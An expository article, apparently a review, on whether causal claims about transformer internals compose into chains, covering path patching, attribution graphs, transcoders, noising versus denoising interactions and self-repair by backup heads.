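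*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a study of a transformer that classifies sprays of particles, uses "path effect" to mean how much one head's output changes when another head is patched. A head in the first layer has path effects of 1.19 to 1.45 on three relay heads and a readout head, and the relay heads have path effects of 0.68 to 0.75 on the readout head. The first-layer head can therefore reach the readout head both directly and through the relays, much as A reaches C in the cancelling network. These path effects are distances, so they have no sign and cannot show whether the two routes reinforce or oppose each other.

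### Combining claims about induction heads

Testing complete paths avoids these problems, but the results for separate claims may not hold for the combined claim. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found this in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs.

They studied induction, in which a model repeats a sequence it has seen before. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 assigns a high probability to "athan". In the simplest explanation, a previous-token head in the first layer marks "athan" as the token that came after "N". An induction head in the second layer, working at the second "N", then finds the marked token and copies it.

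This explanation implies a separate claim about each kind of input to the two induction heads that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had identified. The values should need only the token to be copied and the queries only the current token, both arriving directly along the skip connection. The keys should need only the previous-token head. They scored each claim on ordinary web text, using a scale where 0 per cent means the claim does no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant. They then refined the claims, mainly by letting other first-layer heads pass on information about the token at their own position.

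| Claim about | Explained at first | Explained after refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Queries | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Keys | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

Both times, the combined hypothesis explained less than the weakest of the three separate claims, even though it names more paths than any of them. Its test is stricter because it patches everything that the three separate tests patch, whereas a test of the values alone leaves the queries and keys intact.

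No simple rule predicts the combined score from the others. Adding the unexplained shares of the first three claims gives 133.9 per cent, and multiplying their explained shares would leave 17 per cent explained. The measured figure was 28.2 per cent. The researchers had to test the combination directly, and someone who has found two causal links likewise has to test whether they form a chain.

The queries, keys and values are parallel inputs to the same heads, not links in sequence, so this is not a failure of transitivity. The scores show that each claim was a better approximation when the other two inputs were exactly right. This is a different reason to be cautious about explanations assembled from separately tested parts.

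Extending the hypothesis to let the heads match longer sequences raised the combined score to 55.2 per cent. The researchers then looked at the tokens where the hypothesis did worst and noticed that one induction head also tends to repeat names, such as "Newport", that have appeared before. Adding paths for this behaviour raised the score to 73.5 per cent. So the textbook account of induction was partly right, but it left out much of what these heads do.

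A high score would not prove that the list of paths is complete. If identical components determined an answer by majority vote, any majority of them would score perfectly without the rest.

### Methods that score whole paths

In *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) respond to the problem of transitivity that Mueller raised. They propose verifying that A affects B, that B affects C, and that A affects C along the path through B. If all three hold, they say, we can confirm that A affects C.

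The path test is an improvement, and for a given contrast it makes the other two tests unnecessary, because a change can travel from A through B to C only if it alters B and the altered B alters C. But the conclusion that A affects C follows only if "A affects C" means that A has an effect along this path. In the cancelling network, all three conditions hold, but the end-to-end effect is zero.

The experiments also depart somewhat from the proposal. Chen and colleagues split each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 parts. For each text, they deleted connections between parts as long as the model's top prediction stayed the same. They did this for the original text, for a version without the skill under study, and for the last token alone. A path's score is the share of samples in which it survives in the original text but in neither of the others. A path can therefore score well because its connections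 survived separate deletion tests, even if no one patched the whole path.

Chen and colleagues tested the resulting sets of paths by removing them. Deleting the 325 to 622 paths assigned to a skill preserved the original prediction in at most 8 per cent of samples, compared with 18 to 30 per cent after deleting 500 random paths. The paths clearly matter as a group. But pruning had already removed most of what the model could do without, so deleting even 50 random paths changed the prediction about half the time. Deleting any skill's paths also ruined the predictions on samples of every other skill. Chen and colleagues argue that complex skills contain simpler ones, which may explain some of the damage to other skills, but that damage makes the test poor evidence that particular paths belong to a particular skill.

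IPE (Isolating Path Effects), a method from Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), comes closer to testing single paths. It alters the messages between components along one path from the input embeddings to the output, either removing the path's contribution or replacing it with the contribution from a changed prompt. Brunello and colleagues object that existing techniques patch a whole set of paths that share certain edges. This is true of the stepwise search, in which a change spreads along every route after the receiver, but less so of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method, which can give a single path its own copy of the input. Using IPE, Brunello and colleagues recovered the known circuit for the Mary and John task. Replacing a path's contribution worked better than removing it in GPT-2, but the two did not differ significantly in Qwen2.5.

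The effects of changing paths one at a time add up to the effect of changing them together only in a linear network. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) explains that removing a component is different, because the remaining components then compute something else.

Another approach is to build a path cumulatively. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looks for the layers that a model needs to process the name of a person or thing before it can recall a fact about it. The search starts at the embeddings, makes the longest jump over layers that still yields the right answer, and repeats this from the layer where it landed. Each jump starts from the result of the previous one, so the search tests the steps in combination. The finished path is sufficient for the answer, but the same fact may have several minimal paths of different lengths, so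 finding one does not show that the intact model relies on it.

The result of a whole-path test also depends on which inputs are compared. In experiments by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, GPT-2 small continued prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-" with a number 88.1 per cent of the time. Adding noise to the input of one attention head lowered this to 82.5 per cent, but giving the head a different number lowered it only to 88.0. They suspect that the head helps recognise that the preceding token is a number, which swapping one number for another would not reveal.

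*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses formal verification to address this dependence on single contrasts. It defines a circuit as robust to patching if the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance for every value the components outside it can take over a continuous range of inputs. Such a guarantee would rule out a circuit that looks adequate only because of the prompts chosen for the comparison. The guarantee covers the whole circuit, so a claim about one route within it would still need a separate test.

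## What an attribution graph composes

Path patching sends a change through the model itself, whereas an attribution graph describes a simplified copy of the model, built for one prompt. The copy's links are linear, so researchers can compose them by multiplying along a chain. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed this version of the method at Anthropic and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only experiments on the original model can show whether the copy's chains also exist there.

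### A linear copy for one prompt

MLPs are a major obstacle to linear links, so Ameisen and colleagues replace them with a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder replaces a single MLP. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. A feature's activation equals its weighted input, called the pre-activation, if that input exceeds a threshold, and is zero otherwise.

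The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When it replaced all the model's MLPs, the top prediction matched the original model's on 50 per cent of test prompts. These prompts were harder than ordinary text because the researchers used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.

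To explain a particular answer, the copy has to produce that answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore build what they call a local replacement model:

1. At every layer and token position, they add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. These differences become error nodes in the graph.
2. They fix the attention patterns at their values on this prompt.
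3. They fix the denominators in the model's normalisation steps, which rescale the residual stream before a component reads it.

The local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly, because error nodes supply whatever the transcoder fails to predict. A worse transcoder only makes the error nodes larger, so the exact match is no evidence that the transcoder works like the MLPs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) adds that the match holds only on the given prompt, since the errors are specific to it. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and can diverge further away.

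### Signed edges

The graph's nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* has the value

*A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)*

where *a(s)* is the source's activation and *w(s→t)* is the change in the target's pre-activation for each unit of the source. To find *w*, the researchers take the vector that the source writes and carry it to the target along every linear route, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. They then measure how strongly the target responds to what arrives. Routes through other features do not count towards this edge, because the graph shows them as chains of several edges.

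An edge is therefore a sum over many routes, and opposing contributions can cancel inside it. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) adapted the method to models that generate images, and they also sum each feature's edges over all positions in the image. They warn that this can hide a feature that helps the target in one place and hurts it in another, though they did not find this to be the main limitation in their own cases.

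Since nothing nonlinear lies between source and target, the target's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, write this as

*h(t) = Σₛ A(s→t)*

If a feature receives 3 from one feature, 1 from a token and −2 from an error node, its pre-activation is 2. Mazur and colleagues also separate constants, such as biases, which do not depend on any source. They checked the sum for 86 target features after discarding very small edges. The sum differed from the true value by an average of 7.9 per cent for features that process the image and 5.1 per cent for features that process the text. Pruning the graph raised these errors to 12.4 and 9.1 per cent.

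For a chain from *s* through *m* to *t*, the effect of removing *s* is *a(s) × w(s→m) × w(m→t)*. This formula includes the activation of *s* but not of *m*, so multiplying the two edge values would give the wrong answer. Suppose *s* has an activation of 2 and the weights are 3 and 1. Then *m* has an activation of 6, and both edges have a value of 6. The product of the edge values is 36, but removing *s* lowers the target by only 6.

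Adding these signed products over all chains gives the source's total effect, as in any linear network. In the cancelling network, where *C = ReLU(1 + B − D)* and B and D both equal A, the total is correctly 0. Signed products compose correctly as long as attention, normalisation and the set of active features stay fixed.

### Unsigned influence

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers have to prune it. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output, which they calculate without signs:

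1. Replace every edge value with its absolute value.
2. Divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix *M*.
3. Give each chain a strength equal to the product of its entries in *M*, and add up the strengths of all chains between two nodes.

The entries of *M²* are the total strengths of chains with two edges, those of *M³* cover chains with three edges, and so on. The influence matrix is therefore

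*R = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. *SCAN* (2026) uses the same series to go from one-step to total attributions. A node's final score is its influence on the output tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

For the cancelling network, leaving out the constant 1 in C's input, the calculation starts from these values:

| Edge | Signed value | Entry in *M* |
|---|---|---|
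| A to B | 1 | 1 |
| A to D | 1 | 1 |
| B to C | 1 | 0.5 |
| D to C | −1 | 0.5 |

The chain through B has a strength of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and so does the chain through D. A's influence on C is therefore 1, the highest possible value, even though changing A has no effect on C.

A would get the same score with other weights. If D = 0.8A, B supplies 56 per cent of C's unsigned input and D supplies the other 44 per cent, so A's score is again 1. Making B and D a thousand times less sensitive to A would not change the score either, because influence measures the share of C's input that traces back to A, and all of it does here. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. D would then contribute nothing and B would supply all of C's input, so A's influence would still be 1.

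This is a sensible way to decide which nodes to keep, because anyone who wants to know how C gets its value needs to see both B and D. The edges also keep their signs, so a reader can calculate the net effect. But a high influence score does not show that the output would change if the node did. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) similarly warns that ranking a model's weights by absolute attribution can select connections with opposing effects.

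By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of what remains. *circuit-tracer*, a public package on PyPI for making these graphs, has the same defaults. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. In one graph, the default left 55 nodes, while a threshold of 95 per cent left 236, so whether a chain appears in the published graph depends partly on the threshold. To address this, *CIRCUS* (2026) scores each edge by how many pruning settings it survives. An edge that survives them all could still belong to a chain whose effect another chain cancels.

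### Replacement and completeness scores

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so every chain traced back from the output ends at either a token or an error. The replacement score is the total influence of the tokens, and it would be 1 if no influence came from errors. The completeness score is more lenient and measures how much of the input to the most important nodes does not come from errors.

On one prompt, the graph from the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph from ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement scores differ much more than the completeness scores, probably because ordinary transcoders produce longer chains. On another prompt, the average path from a token to the output had 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. If errors supply a fifth of every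 node's input, the share of influence that comes from the tokens falls from 64 per cent over two steps to 41 per cent over four.

The later *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, at about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness. However, both scores come from the graph alone, without changing anything in the original model, and both ignore signs. With the constant left out, the cancelling network has no error nodes and would score a perfect 1 on each.

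A closer copy of the original model also does not always get a better replacement score. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, at organisations including Anthropic, EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, trained many kinds of transcoder on GPT-2. Fine-tuning the transcoders end to end brought the predictions of the model with replaced MLPs closer to those of the original, but did not improve the replacement score.

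### Attention that would have changed

If A changes, the original model may attend to different words. The graph cannot show this because its attention patterns are fixed. Ferrando and Voita's traces cannot show it either.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because an induction head finds the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer but does not show how matching "Aunt" led the model to it. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" back to a feature that is active after the correct option, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

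A low influence score is therefore weak evidence that a word did not matter. When the 18-layer model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" scored very low for influence on "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word affected the answer mainly by altering attention.

Attention is difficult to include in an attribution graph because a head's score for a position depends on the product of a query and a key. Ameisen and colleagues suggested attributing the score to pairs of features, one from the query side and one from the key side. But with 100 active features at each of the two positions, every head has 10,000 pairs to consider. Lindsey and colleagues mentioned an extension that accounts for attention, but said nobody had yet reproduced it on open models. In 2026, Draye and colleagues still froze attention and called attributing it an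 important next step.

### Features that switch on or off

The graph's arithmetic holds only while the same features stay active. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 0.8 and a pre-activation of 1.0, of which A supplies 0.3. The graph predicts that removing A would lower the feature's activation to 0.7. But that is below the threshold, so the feature switches off and its activation falls from 1.0 to 0. Its contribution to everything downstream therefore changes by more than three times as much as the graph predicts.

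A change can also switch on a feature that was inactive and therefore missing from the graph. Inhibited inhibitors are an example, and tracing by production misses them too. In Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. When the suppression succeeds, the "can't answer" features are inactive, and the default graph does not show what kept them off. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". They expect such comparisons to be important in many analyses, so a method that works on a single prompt may still need a second one to find all the relevant features.

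### Errors and alternative routes

The graph fixes each error node at the transcoder's error on the original prompt. In the real model, changing an earlier component could also change that error. The chain therefore omits any influence that passes through the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. In a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could see that refusal features were active later but could not trace what activated them.

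Even without errors, the transcoder may produce the right activations through a different mechanism from the original model's. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, each strengthening the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1 that wrote directly to later layers. This made the graph easier to read but hid features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced one another. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model contains this reinforcement, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents the model's mechanism.

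A cross-layer graph can leave out intermediate steps that the model uses. If the model really passes Copenhagen through seven stages, damaging the fourth could change the answer, but the graph would not contain a fourth stage.

### Tests by perturbation

Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by changing features in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graphs' predictions. They point out that this is a poor test of direct edges, which are almost bound to pass. If attention stays frozen, a feature's output reaches the next feature through the same fixed weights used to calculate the edge.

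Suppose the graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a certain token. Suppressing A lowers B "for free", in the researchers' words, but C and the token may not respond as expected, so their response is the evidence that matters for a claim about the chain.

The researchers usually use constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate what the MLP outputs in that range would be with a feature changed, and hold those outputs fixed while later layers respond. This prevents them from counting a cross-layer feature's effect twice, but it also blocks indirect effects within the range. They generally use the range with the largest effect and change several related features together.

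Researchers also often reverse a feature's activation instead of setting it to zero, because a smaller change may not alter the answer. In the acronym example, reversing the "say _A" feature had only a minor effect on the output, but multiplying its activation by −5 had a visible effect. Such tests show that a route can carry an effect in the expected direction, but they are weaker evidence of how much the route contributes when the model runs normally.

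A more specific test used the sum 36 + 59. The graph for Haiku had one set of paths for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last column and kept the tens digit. This fits the graph well. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 in 59 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The paths for size and last digit seem partly separate, but the graph predicted the exact answer in only one of the two cases.

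In a broader test, the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the size of the ablation's effect. Influence also predicted effects on the output better than direct edges or activation strength did. In the three prompts for which they show individual results, few pairs of features had high influence but no effect. Strong cancellation may therefore be uncommon, at least in these graphs.

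This evidence has gaps that matter for composition. The researchers measured only the absolute size of each effect, so a feature that raised another when it should have lowered it would still count as a success. They also kept attention fixed and used constrained patching over up to three layers, which removed some of the indirect routes where effects could cancel. Mazur and colleagues found similar correlations, 0.66 and 0.69, when they compared smaller and larger graphs for 30 targets against ablations in the original image model.

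Another test made the same perturbation in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. Over further layers, the directions drifted apart gradually, while the sizes of the effects could diverge drastically. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the replacement model keeps its normalisation denominators fixed, whereas those in the original adjust to the perturbation. Larger transcoders were slightly less faithful in this test.

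The graphs therefore predict effects reasonably well a few layers after a change and much less well many layers later. Attention was frozen in both models, so even this comparison leaves out one of the main ways they could differ. These average results are not enough evidence for a long chain from an early word to the answer.

### Graphs as hypotheses

Ameisen and colleagues present attribution graphs as a way to generate hypotheses, which researchers must then test on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues also call the graphs "circuit hypotheses". This seems the right way to read them, and it answers many of the objections above, because a graph can lead to a useful experiment even if its influence scores hide cancellation.

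Others describe the graphs in stronger terms. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) says that edges represent "causal contributions between nodes", which is accurate for the linear copy but still needs testing in the model. Yang and colleagues claim that their circuits are genuine causal mechanisms, but they ran all their interventions on a model with transcoders in place of its MLPs and judged the results qualitatively. Their experiments can confirm that a graph describes the copy, but not that the original model works the same way.

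Mazur and colleagues use a stricter test. They use a transcoder to compute only the MLP that contains the altered feature, leave the rest of the image model unchanged, and judge the final image. In ten of their experiments, annotators labelled the images without knowing which came from an intervention.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) raise a more basic objection, that a transcoder's Jacobian may not match the original MLP's. A Jacobian is the table of slopes for how each part of the output responds to a small change in each part of the input. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the two Jacobians had a similarity of only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of this came from features that closely copied a single neuron, while the other features together reached only about 0.05. Any chain that passes through an MLP relies on these slopes,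 so a graph could mispredict the effects of even changes too small to switch any feature on or off.

The features that did not copy neurons were also less stable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the same transcoder twice from different random starting points, most features from one run had no close match in the other. In a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 recurred. A chain whose middle step is a feature that did not recur might therefore look different if the transcoder were retrained, even though the language model had not changed. In two cross-layer transcoders, features that used their connections to later layers more tended to resemble neurons less. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that these connections do not match the original computation.

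Their result may be compatible with the similarity of 0.8 that Ameisen and colleagues found one layer after a perturbation. The two teams studied different models and transcoders, and comparing Jacobians counts every direction in which the input could change, including directions that may rarely matter in practice. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they measured only slopes and did not test whether the transcoders respond correctly to interventions.

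Using neurons as the nodes would avoid the transcoder's errors. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does this and tests its circuits in the original model by replacing everything outside them with average values. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a copy of the model made from a small number of active neurons, with a simple linear correction, matched the original's predictions better than transcoders did. But graphs made from neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs made from one of the two transcoder families they compared, so the replacement score and the match with the model can rank graphs differently.

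Testing a circuit as a whole leaves its internal chains uncertain, as it did for the Mary and John circuit. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) likewise notes that such tests reflect only final performance. To test a particular chain, a researcher would have to change its first item in the original model, let the model recompute attention, and measure both the intermediate steps and the answer.

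A successful test would apply to the prompt and contrast the researcher used. Lindsey and colleagues describe the graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model added 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers. They also note that transcoders can break up the geometry of a model's representations. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs for the same task instead show separate features for different combinations of digits. A reader could get the wrong idea of how the model adds, even if each graph correctly explains its own sum.

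## Interaction, backup and averaging

The strength of a link can depend on what the rest of the network is doing. Two heads may each look unimportant because either can do the job alone, or each may look essential because neither works without the other. In both cases, the effect measured by patching one head depends partly on how the two heads work together.

### Splitting a patching effect

Vaidyanathan and colleagues divide a patching result into a part that belongs to the component and a part that depends on its surroundings. They use causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that asks how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate variable. A component M and its bypass can each carry their value from the original prompt (1) or from the changed prompt (0), which gives four possible outputs. With M's state written first, these are *Y₁₁*, *Y₁₀*, *Y₀₁* and *Y₀₀*,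 and the effects are

*pure indirect effect = Y₁₀ − Y₀₀*

*pure direct effect = Y₀₁ − Y₀₀*

*interaction = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀*

The three add up to *Y₁₁ − Y₀₀*, the end-to-end effect of changing the prompt. Denoising M gives the pure indirect effect. Noising M gives *Y₁₁ − Y₀₁*, which equals the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this sum the natural indirect effect, but Pearl used that name for the pure indirect effect, so the term can mean either one depending on the paper.

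In the examples below, M and its bypass are both 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the changed one. In the last two rows, M is B and the bypass is D.

| Output | Pure indirect (denoising) | Pure direct | Interaction | Noising | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if both are on | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 if either is on | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Their sum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cancelling network, ReLU(1 + B − D) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
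| The same without the constant, ReLU(B − D) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In the cancelling network, the four outputs are 1, 2, 0 and 1. The pure indirect effect is 2 − 1 = 1, the pure direct effect is 0 − 1 = −1, and the interaction is 1 − 2 − 0 + 1 = 0. Noising and denoising both measure B's contribution as 1, yet changing A makes no difference to C. Transitivity can therefore fail without any interaction, and a researcher cannot rule out the failure by checking that the two methods give the same result. Without the constant, noising does not detect B's effect, because C is already 0 and the ReLU prevents it from falling further.

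The pure indirect effect has its own problem when an earlier component W feeds both M and the bypass. Sending W's change through M alone requires giving W one value for M and another for the bypass. Statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. Ordinary experiments cannot isolate the effect along that path, because a patient in a medical trial, for example, cannot have two values of the same variable at once. Skip connections create this structure around every component of a transformer. Researchers can still compute the effect there, because software can store both values, but the combination may never occur when the model runs normally.

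### When interaction is small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, for a smooth network,

*interaction = δ_M · H δ_B*

where *δ_M* is the change in the component's output, *δ_B* is the change in what the bypass carries, and *H* measures how sharply the model's output curves between the four runs. The interaction is zero if either change is zero, or if the effects of the two changes simply add. They always add when everything downstream is affine, meaning linear apart from a constant. If the curvature stays the same, halving both changes cuts the interaction to a quarter, whereas the separate effects fall only by about half.

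Similar prompts therefore produce little interaction. This explains why noising and denoising ranked heads almost identically for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in only one word. For the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, the correlation between the rankings was 0.919 when the changed prompts swapped the two names, but 0.509 when they used three unrelated names. The lowest correlation was 0.10, for GPT-2 XL on the task of completing a year with a larger number.

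Choosing similar prompts is only a partial remedy, because it can hide the components of interest. A prompt with the names swapped still contains a repeated name, so it cannot reveal the heads that detect repetition. Noising with those prompts would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, although one of them ranks second when the changed prompts use unrelated names.

Interaction is also rare in the small transformers that researchers often use to test circuit-finding methods. A tool called Tracr compiles these models from short programs, so the correct circuit is known in advance. Tracr stores each program variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no measurable interaction for any component. A method that does well on these models may therefore still fail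 on a trained model.

### Interaction in the Mary and John circuit

The strongest name mover in GPT-2 small is L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9). Its pure indirect effect on the logit difference is 2.575, the highest of all 144 heads. Its interaction is −2.281, so noising measures an effect of only 0.294 and ranks the head twelfth. Inserting L9H9's original output into a run on the changed prompt raises the logit difference a lot, but replacing that output in a run on the original prompt lowers it only slightly.

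The induction head L5H5 shows the opposite pattern. Its pure effect is 0.020 and its interaction is 1.062, so noising gives 1.082. Information about the repeated name is useless unless later heads can act on it. Neither pure effects nor noising results measure a head's contribution independently of context. Ranking heads by pure effect would leave out eight of the nine heads at the start of the circuit, while ranking them by noising results places the name mover L9H9 and four backup heads that resemble name movers lower.

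Groups of heads interact too. Replacing the 26 heads of the circuit with their activations from the changed prompt lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The larger replacement lowered it less on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Replacing the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they help in that case, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been replaced, so in that case they were pushing towards the wrong name. Whether these heads help or harm depends on the state of the circuit, so no single number could describe their link to the answer.

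### What the sign of a pairwise interaction means

To measure how two heads depend on each other, Vaidyanathan and colleagues noise each one separately and then both together. The pairwise interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the two separate effects, which equals the change in one head's effect when the other is already noised. If one head feeds the other, noising both does little more damage than noising one, so the interaction is negative. If each can replace the other, noising both does more damage than the sum of the separate effects, so the interaction is positive. These signs are the reverse of those in the table above because the order of subtraction is reversed.

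All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine earlier heads had negative interactions, between −0.004 and −0.503, which supports the order of the chain that Wang and colleagues proposed. In a linear network, the size of a negative interaction between an earlier and a later head would equal the earlier head's effect through the later one. L5H5's interactions with the four S-inhibition heads add up to −1.013, compared with a measured effect of 1.082, so almost all of its effect seems to pass through them. The calculation cannot be exact, because the interactions for another induction head, L6H9, add up to −0.520, while that head's whole effect is only 0.443. Routes through two S-inhibition heads may be counted twice, and the model is not linear.

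The interaction between two components can be negative even when the earlier one has no overall effect on the answer. In the cancelling network, noising B alone lowers C by 1, but noising A, either alone or with B, leaves C unchanged. The interaction between A and B is therefore −1, as expected if A feeds B.

Positive interactions are harder to interpret, because the sign of an interaction means little without the signs of the two separate effects. The S-inhibition heads have positive interactions with the two negative name movers, which push towards the wrong name, but the two groups do not back each other up. Noising the S-inhibition head L8H6 halves the harmful effect of the negative name mover L10H7, from −1.25 to −0.62. This change is in the positive direction, so the interaction is positive even though L10H7 depends on L8H6.

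Pairwise tests can also correct a published chain. Earlier researchers had described the first few MLPs in GPT-2's circuit for comparing years largely as a sequence. But ablating MLP 1 lowered the logit difference by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of the separate effects (0.891). The two MLPs therefore partly replace each other, which tests of single MLPs could not have revealed.

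### Backup heads

Philosophers call the trainee assassin case preemption, because one cause operates and a backup would otherwise have taken over. In overdetermination, two causes operate and either alone would have been enough. Mueller gives preemption and overdetermination as further reasons to think that patching misses causes.

Something like preemption happens in language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers while a model recalled facts and found that another attention layer then had a larger effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the increase made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. It is puzzling because nobody removes layers in normal use, so it is not obvious why training would produce it. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair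 for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed it, but the repair was imperfect, and removing a head usually still made a small difference.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, returned to the Mary and John task. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their usual outputs prevented this increase and lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so their response does protect the answer.

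Their method for finding backups removes the main heads first, then looks for heads whose removal has a larger effect than it did before. This order is provably necessary, because a backup that does nothing in the intact model can have the same activation, slope and ablation effect as an irrelevant head, and no score based on those three measurements can tell them apart. Their method ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model.

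That comparison somewhat favours the new method, since Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers and seeing which heads responded. Gong and colleagues also tested the method on twelve cases from four mechanisms, using the amount of repair each head carried as the standard. The correlation was positive in eleven cases but averaged only 0.12. Researchers must also specify which heads to remove first.

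### Does anything switch on?

"Backup" suggests a component that waits for a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair mostly comes from components that were already working against the one removed. Suppose that

*answer = A + R*

*R = 0.5 − 0.7A*

When A is 1, R is −0.2 and the answer is 0.8. Removing A raises R to 0.5, so the answer falls by only 0.3, to 0.5, instead of by the full 1. R rises because A no longer lowers it, and the equations stay the same. But because R's contribution changes from negative to positive, R looks like a backup that has just switched on. This is the cancelling network with a partial bypass, in which A adds 1 to the answer directly and subtracts 0.7 through R.

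To test the idea, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They gradually changed these neurons from their values on a true statement to their values on the matching false one, or the reverse, and measured what 81 later components contributed at each step. The contribution of a backup that switches on should bend at some point, whereas that of a component like R should follow a straight line.

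Straight lines fitted the results fairly well. Of the 81 components, 52 reliably opposed the main neurons and 16 reliably reinforced them. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the results at two settings in between, with R² values of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. But each point is an average over about 500 prompts. If a component switched on at a different setting for each prompt, the average could also look like a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one task, and they chose the components because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong".

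The interactions Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured suggest that both kinds of component exist. One of the known backup heads, L11H2, has an effect of −0.36 in the intact model and +0.24 once the name movers are removed, much like R. Another, L10H2, goes from 0.05 to 0.31, which is closer to a true backup. Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers barely respond to the removal, so a head can do the same job as another without compensating when that head is removed.

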